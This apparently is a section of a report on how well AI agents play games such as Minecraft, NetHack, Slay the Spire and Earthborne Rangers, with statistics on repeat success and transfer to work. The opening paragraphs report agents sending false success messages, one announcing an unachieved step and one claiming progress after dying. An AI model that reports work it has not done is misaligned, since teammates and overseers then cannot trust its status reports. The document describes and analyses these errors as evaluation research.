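The four agents relied on one another's messages, so one false report could have misled the whole team. In one case, auratian's program announced a success that had not happened. The program could send the message without first checking whether the step had worked. Two minutes later, auratian retracted the claim and explained that it came from "an unguarded script branch".

In another case, janesick burned to death and one second later reported that it was coming back with twelve portions of blaze powder. The agent gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Janesick's program may have sent a message it had prepared before the death.

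Both corrections came much faster than in Hu's Pokémon test, where a model followed a false note for more than 1,800 turns. The Minecraft agents had better conditions for catching errors. They had instructions to verify results, and every program returned fresh data about the player's health and belongings. They also had teammates whose information didn't come from the agent that had made the mistake. Faldor and colleagues describe only these two corrections and do not count the false reports the team missed.

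The agents also shared lessons with each other. After 19 minutes, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command. All four agents used a helper function that avoids the problem, and it appears in 655 programs. When a flying monster called a Ghast destroyed a pile of dropped items, one agent posted a rule for avoiding such losses, and two minutes later another posted the cause and a fix. Still, 22% of all programs ended in an error.

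A fifth agent watched the run and checked the players' claims against the record. The evidence for the win comes from the server's log, which doesn't depend on the agents' reports.

### What the Minecraft result is worth

The most important limitation Faldor and colleagues acknowledge is that Mineflayer gave the agents privileged information and planned their routes around obstacles. They write that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, remains much harder.

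The game was on Easy difficulty, which reduces the damage from monsters and prevents death from hunger. The server restarted six times. The team won on the researchers' first launch, but a single run can't show how reliably it would win again.

The agents probably didn't look up a strategy during the run, although they had a web search tool, which they normally use for software work. Faldor and colleagues report that none of the agents' Minecraft programs used the network and that neither the chat nor the observer's report mentions a web source. This doesn't quite rule out that an agent used the separate search tool.

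The paper compares the 27 hours with a median of 45 hours for human players. But four agents played at once, for a total of about 109 player-hours, so they were not faster than people in total playing time. Human experts are also much faster, with a record of under seven minutes for finishing a random world.

Playing up to the win cost about \$520 at Google's introductory price, or \$1,040 at the standard price, which is low for such a long task. The players made roughly 24,000 model calls and processed 1.35 billion input tokens. The cost was low partly because 91% of the input was text that the system had already processed in earlier calls and could reuse at a lower price.

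Faldor and colleagues call their Gemini team's win the first complete and autonomous one in Minecraft with only standard tools and no scouted world. Two hobby projects also killed the dragon, but each had help that those conditions rule out. On 15 September 2026, a single Claude Opus 5 agent did it on Normal difficulty, which is harder, but people had given it 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other project combined a planner with a model that selects actions. It played on Peaceful difficulty, which removes most hostile creatures, in a fixed world that speedrunners use.

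### A failed recovery in Minecraft

Astra fared worse in a 141-hour Minecraft test by the company Vals AI. It got further than any other model and collected valuable items for the late stages of the game, but it stored them all in one chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes, then destroyed the chest, the items and Astra's bed, which had set where Astra would reappear after dying. Astra then spent several hours farming potatoes (Tom's Hardware, *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*).

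Nothing in the reported behaviour requires reading the farming as a sign of sadness or lost motivation, as the headline and much of the article do. Astra noticed the loss only some time after the explosion, and didn't recover from it. Some farming would have been sensible, because a player who starts again needs food, but several hours of it brought the agent no closer to replacing its equipment.

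One possible cause is that the agent had no working plan for starting again and kept repeating a safe action that always succeeded. Gemini showed a similar tendency late in its Pokémon runs. The agent's notes may also have still described a stage of the game that it could no longer continue from. The article doesn't establish which explanation is right.

The loss was so severe partly because of an earlier planning mistake, which was to keep every valuable item in one place, where one explosion could destroy them all. The Gemini team also lost important items more than once, but its four players could share the work of replacing them and could reach dropped items before they disappeared. This isn't a fair comparison of the two models, since a lone Gemini agent might have had the same trouble as Astra.

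Tom's Hardware also writes that no AI system had ever got further in Minecraft. This was no longer true when the article appeared on 16 September, because the Claude Opus 5 agent had killed the dragon the day before. Astra's run is still useful to compare with the successful ones, because it shows that a model that finished Portal and won NetHack within the same month could spend hours on an activity that didn't advance its goal.

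### Winning NetHack by search

In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues at Antithesis, a software-testing company, reported a far higher success figure for NetHack than any agent had achieved. Their system finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of the game's seeds, the numbers that determine its random events, and the median time on those seeds is under two minutes. They also say it can win with any kind of character, not only strong ones like Valkyries.

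Antithesis's product grew out of fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A user describes part of what the test should do, and the system searches for inputs that complete it. The aim is usually to reach a rare state in which the software fails, but in NetHack it is to reach the equally rare state in which the hero has won. Ryan and colleagues also had AI agents use the tool, so part of the strategy came from language models.

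The search explores many branches of the same game. If the hero dies in one branch, the system can continue from an earlier point in another. A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a game consists of 20 dangerous stages and the hero survives each with a probability of 50%. A player with one life wins with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.000001$$

or about once in a million games. A player who can return to the start of a stage after each death needs two attempts per stage on average, so

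$$\frac{20}{0.5} = 40$$

attempts at single stages are enough for a win. The player is no more skilled than before, but the errors no longer compound. Real stages are not independent, since a hero may survive one of them in such bad shape that the next is hopeless. A search can deal with this by going back further and trying a different branch.

Branching also removes much of the uncertainty about hidden state. Suppose one of two unknown potions would save the hero and the other would kill it. An agent with one life has to gather evidence first or take the risk, but a search can try each potion in a separate branch and keep the branch where the hero survives. The search doesn't need a belief state because it can test each choice before committing to it.

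The search produces a winning path for one seed. In a different dungeon, the same key presses would soon walk the hero into a wall, so the system has to search again for each new seed. It can do this very quickly, but only where it can run and rewind copies of the game. SWAGGINZZZ used the same advantage in 2019, when it worked out a live game's seed and rehearsed on copies.

The 80% counts seeds on which at least one branch reached a win, even though any number of other branches may have ended in death. It is therefore not comparable to Astra's success rate, which counts both of its failed games. The measure suits Antithesis's purpose, because a software tester needs to find only one sequence of inputs that triggers a bug. Searching many possible games for a win is a different task from playing one unfamiliar game to the end without being able to undo bad decisions.

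## Whether success repeats and carries over to new conditions

GPT-6 Astra won one of its three NetHack games, and the Gemini agents won Minecraft in their only run. Before calling this behaviour robust, we would want to know whether the agents would win again, cope with changed conditions and improve with practice, and how much they depend on having read about the game.

### How often an agent would win again

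An agent's true success rate is the share of games it would win if it played a very large number under the same conditions. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed result. The usual method for small samples excludes a rate if, at that rate, either a result at least as good as the observed one or a result at least as bad would occur less than 2.5% of the time.

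An agent with a true rate of 2.5% wins a single game 2.5% of the time, so one win in one game is compatible with any rate from 2.5% to 100%. For one win in three games, the lower and upper limits are the solutions of

$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.025 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = 0.025$$

which are 0.8% and 91%.

| Result | True success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 1 win in 1 game | 2.5% to 100% |
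| 1 win in 3 games | 0.8% to 91% |
| 8 wins in 10 games | 44% to 97% |
| 10 wins in 10 games | 69% to 100% |
| 50 wins in 50 games | 93% to 100% |

An agent that loses three in ten games on average could still win ten in a row, the standard that Küttler and colleagues proposed for solving NetHack.

How people choose which runs to report also matters. If a player decides in advance to stop at the first win, and it comes in the third game, the interval's upper limit falls from 91% to 84%. First wins also attract attention, while other people's failed attempts often go unreported. The interval applies only to the conditions tested, so more games as a Valkyrie would not show how well Astra plays a Tourist.

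### Succeeding every time

Someone who relies on an agent every day needs it to succeed every time, which can be rare even when its average success rate is high. A stricter measure, often written pass^k, is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent, an agent with a success rate of $p$ scores $p^k$, the same formula as for the steps of a long task. An agent with a 90% success rate has a 59% chance of succeeding in five attempts out of five, and a 35% chance of succeeding in ten out of ten. To have a 90% chance of ten successes in a row, it needs a success rate of about 99%.

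When a test covers several tasks, evaluators have to calculate the chance of repeated success for each task before averaging. Suppose two agents both average 80% on ten tasks. The first succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so its chance of completing a given task five times in a row is only 33%. The second always completes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, so its average for five successes in a row is still 80%. The second agent is easier to use because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

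If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, an unbiased estimate of its chance of succeeding $k$ times in a row is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For eight successes in ten runs and $k=3$, this is 56/120, or 47%.

Many published results count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, rather than only if every attempt does. An agent with a 20% success rate solves a task at least once in five attempts 67% of the time, but succeeds in all five only 0.03% of the time. He and colleagues nearly doubled their robot's success rate in this way, by selecting the best past runs.

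In Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower, repeated success depends heavily on the difficulty setting. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that models could barely beat the game only months earlier. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Astra now wins 98% of runs at the base difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% and the best people win an estimated 85%. If runs are independent, Astra would win three in a row 94% of the time at the base difficulty but 0.5% of the time at the hardest, where a top human player would do so 61% of the time.

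### A grid world that changes during the game

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) built a game to test what happens when conditions change, which repeating a test doesn't show. The agent has to collect three key fragments in a grid and open a door within a step limit, such as 200 steps. It sees only the 5-by-5 patch around it. It can use energy to look further or reveal hidden squares, and it can interact with special tiles whose effects it has to discover.

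The game disturbs the agent in several ways:

- Up to 20% of the squares it sees may be wrong, and up to 10% of its moves fail at random.
- Dangerous squares can spread.
- Every 25 steps, the "weather" may change, which alters how reliable actions are and how much energy they use.
- Every 50 steps, the game moves the agent to another square.
- Every 100 steps, the agent's own abilities drift. For example, its moves may fail more often or looking around may cost more.

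Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran five models on 50 random games for each of three grid sizes, with all the disturbances switched on. The last column gives the average number of steps in games the model won.

| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid | Steps per win, smallest to largest grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 35, 51, 85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 23, 32, 42 |
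| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 43, 37, 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 31, 55, 53 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 2% | 0% | 0% | 110, –, – |

Gemini 3 Pro came first on the smallest and largest grids but third on the middle one. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, beat GPT-5.2 by two games on the largest grid. The paper concludes that the best model depends on how well its strategy suits the conditions. That may be true, but 50 games are too few to establish it. On the largest grid, Gemini 3 Pro's 38% success rate is compatible with a true rate of 25% to 53%, and GPT-5.2's 26% with a true rate of 15% to 40%.

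The models played differently. GPT-5 mini used more of its early steps to look around and reveal squares, and it needed the fewest steps when it won. Qwen3 drained most of its energy early by interacting with tiles with unknown effects.

These results are also weaker evidence about drift than the design suggests. Drift starts at step 100, but wins by the four better models took 23 to 85 steps on average, so most of them probably came before the agent's abilities had changed.

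### When disturbance helped

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then switched off all the disturbances except one and varied its strength. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with a moderate amount of noise than with less. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the game moved it every ten steps. This may be because these moves take an agent that is searching the wrong part of the grid to another part.

But each of these settings had only five games. An agent with the same 50% success rate in every setting would win at least four of five games 19% of the time, and at most one another 19% of the time. With four models and many settings, some large changes in success rate would occur by chance.

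Agents also tended to win more often when the map had hidden squares. The paper attributes this to more careful investigation, but hidden squares may simply make the game easier to win, because they can turn into key fragments or into special tiles that can produce them. The agent needs three fragments, and the default map contains only two. Each of the map's two special tiles has a 50% chance of producing another if the agent has enough energy, so without hidden squares even a perfect player would find a third fragment in only about 75% of games. The success rates therefore understate how well the agents played.

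The models date from early 2026 or before, so the percentages are probably out of date. The method is still useful because testers can change one condition at a time and see whether an agent adjusts. Larchenko and colleagues' robot failed to cook bacon after its tray moved 41 cm, but it encountered that change only by accident.

### Learning from practice: Earthborne Rangers

An agent that fails under new conditions could still be useful if it improved with practice. Epoch AI tests for such improvement with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card game in which the player explores a wilderness. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the five-day opening once, and the score is how many of 21 objectives the player achieves.

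In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), models played the opening of a board game 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. The models stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert human had achieved, and their scores barely changed over 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones from the start.

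Much of the problem was fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so taking less fatigue leaves more time for objectives.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The agents often pursued an objective without first dealing with nearby threats. They also explored too little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Agents could use most of their playthroughs to experiment, but they tried few kinds of deck. Opus 4.8 tried only a quarter to a fifth as many as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. OdysseyArena's agents also settled on a strategy early.

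### How the Earthborne Rangers result changed

The July finding no longer holds for the best models. According to Epoch AI's author page *Benjamin Ou*, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one very strong card. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the card let players avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel, and that the best human tester had used it too. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September to measure more than whether a model can find one trick.

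Finding the trick is still an achievement, since earlier models had used the card without exploiting its full strength. The ban also puts the newer models at a slight disadvantage in comparisons with people, because the human testers played in July and August, when the card was still legal. Even so, Epoch AI reports that leading models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

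A high score doesn't show that an agent learned from practice, because it may have played well from the start. Epoch AI therefore runs each model under two conditions. In one, it has ten playthroughs, of which the last two count. In the other, it has only two, and both count. If $B_{10}$ and $B_2$ are the better of the two counted scores in each condition, the learning score is

$$L = B_{10} - B_2$$

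In July, learning scores were zero or negative, within the margin of error. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 may be missing from that list because its large gain came in only one version of the test.

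The "almost as much as humans" result depends on how one measures human learning. Each person can play the game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI compares people's last two playthroughs with their first two. Since the first two didn't count, people may have experimented more in them, which would make their later improvement look larger. But Epoch AI reviewed the transcripts and found that people had tried to do well from the beginning. The sample was also small, at 13 people.

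The harness can matter as much as practice. Epoch AI varied how long an agent's history could grow before compaction. When compaction happened earlier, at 250,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. GPT-5.5's gain equals 2.8 of the 21 objectives, about as much as most leading models gained from eight extra playthroughs in October.

Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, criticised the test for making learning harder than necessary. It found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It suggested requiring agents to reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. The test is therefore better evidence of how well agents learn with ordinary tools than of how well they could learn with the best ones.

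An agent can also store what it learns in a program. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a bot for the strategy game StarCraft and lets it test the bot in practice games. The number of practice games against the strongest bots was the best predictor of a model's score, but better models may choose stronger opponents, so the practice may not have caused the higher scores. Astra came first overall, but its bots won only 7% of their games against three of the best bots written by people.

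### Walkthroughs in the training data

A high score on a famous game may come partly from guides in the model's training data, as with Fable 5's memorised walkthrough of *Pokémon*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which examines written tests rather than games, attributes models' scores to a mix of memorisation, real generalisation within familiar domains and reliance on surface patterns. It compares a model that has seen a benchmark to a student who received the exam questions in advance.

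Test designers have several defences, and each leaves something open:

- **Random levels.** A memorised route is useless in NetHack, but advice about monsters and potions still applies.
- **Hidden levels.** Unpublished games like those of ARC Prize keep exact solutions out of the training data, but don't prevent practice on similar games.
- **Altered rules.** A low score on a game like those in *Learn2Play Bench* may mean that the model can't give up an old assumption, even if it can learn rules that don't conflict with one.
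- **Obscure or new games.** These work until people publish guides and the next models train on them.

Slay the Spire allows a direct comparison between an older game and a new one, because the original came out nearly a decade ago and its sequel only in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, twice its rate in the original. That setting is easier than the original's, but Astra also did better relative to people. Its win rate was about a fifth of the top human rate in the original and more than a third in the sequel, where the best players win about 95% of runs. If memorised guides explained most of Astra's success, it would more likely have done better in the original. Prior knowledge may still have helped, since the sequel shares many ideas with the original.

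One reply is that using prior knowledge well is itself a skill. People also read guides and compare new games with old ones, and an employer would want an accountant who had read about tax law. The Minecraft agents' long fight with the dragon also suggests that knowing the right facts is not enough to win. The *Earthborne Rangers* agents at first gained little from an experienced player's advice, although Epoch AI later found a larger effect with more detailed, step-by-step instructions.

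The reply is convincing when the agent's real task is as well documented as the game, but much weaker when the task depends on information no model has read. Doubao (2026), a research site of the Chinese company ByteDance, gives private records and internal tools as examples. A Pokémon score that depends on a walkthrough poorly predicts how an agent would handle a company's undocumented software.

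### Do game scores predict performance at work?

Companies often justify game tests by their resemblance to work. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* argues that Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, tests the same communication and negotiation that agents need in business. This resemblance is a reason to look for a connection between performance in the game and at work, but only comparing scores in both settings can show whether one exists. Even two similar desktop tests can rank agents differently, as when several rankings reversed once users chose the tasks.

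*CivWorldBench* (2026) scored models on predicting events in a simulated world and compared the results with their scores on three tests of forecasting real events. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, but each came from only four to six models, and with four models even a correlation of 0.94 isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pooling the groups gave a correlation of 0.73, which would be unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.009$). This is good evidence that models that forecast well in a simulation also tend to forecast well in reality, but it doesn't show that success in a game such as NetHack carries over to work such as accounting.

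A correlation may also exist only because some models are better at almost everything. To check this, one can fit a formula such as

$$W_m = \alpha + \beta C_m + \gamma G_m + \varepsilon_m$$

Here $W_m$ is how well model $m$ does at work, $C_m$ is its general capability as measured by other tests, $G_m$ is its game score, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the remaining error. The game adds useful information only if $\gamma$ is clearly different from 0 and the formula also predicts $W_m$ for models that researchers didn't use to fit it.

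*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) applied this kind of check to multiple-choice tests of common sense. It examined whether scores on these tests improved predictions for unfamiliar families of models, after accounting for model size and scores on general tests. The common-sense scores were uneven predictors of performance on tasks that require interpreting language in context, even though these tasks are much more like the original tests than office work is like a game.

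Training experiments also provide evidence about transfer, because they change only how much a model has practiced a game. In *lmgame-Bench*, practice at Sokoban improved a small model's results in a simulated shop but made it worse at database queries.

The closest thing to a direct comparison in late 2026 comes from Epoch AI's own work. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Each model had its own workspace and about as much information as a new employee. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 roughly tied for first place, but neither met Epoch AI's standards reliably. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test in which none of six models met the standard for employees.

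Astra led at Slay the Spire's base difficulty and tied for first at this work, as one would expect if general capability drives both. Six models are far too few to estimate $\gamma$, and one attempt per task shows little about reliability. But the level of performance differs greatly between games and research. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by experiment and usually needed fewer actions than the median human. At Epoch AI, designing informative experiments and interpreting their results were among the tasks where models fell short. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the screen changes after every action and a level ends when the player has solved it, whereas a researcher has to decide what is worth testing and when the evidence is good enough.
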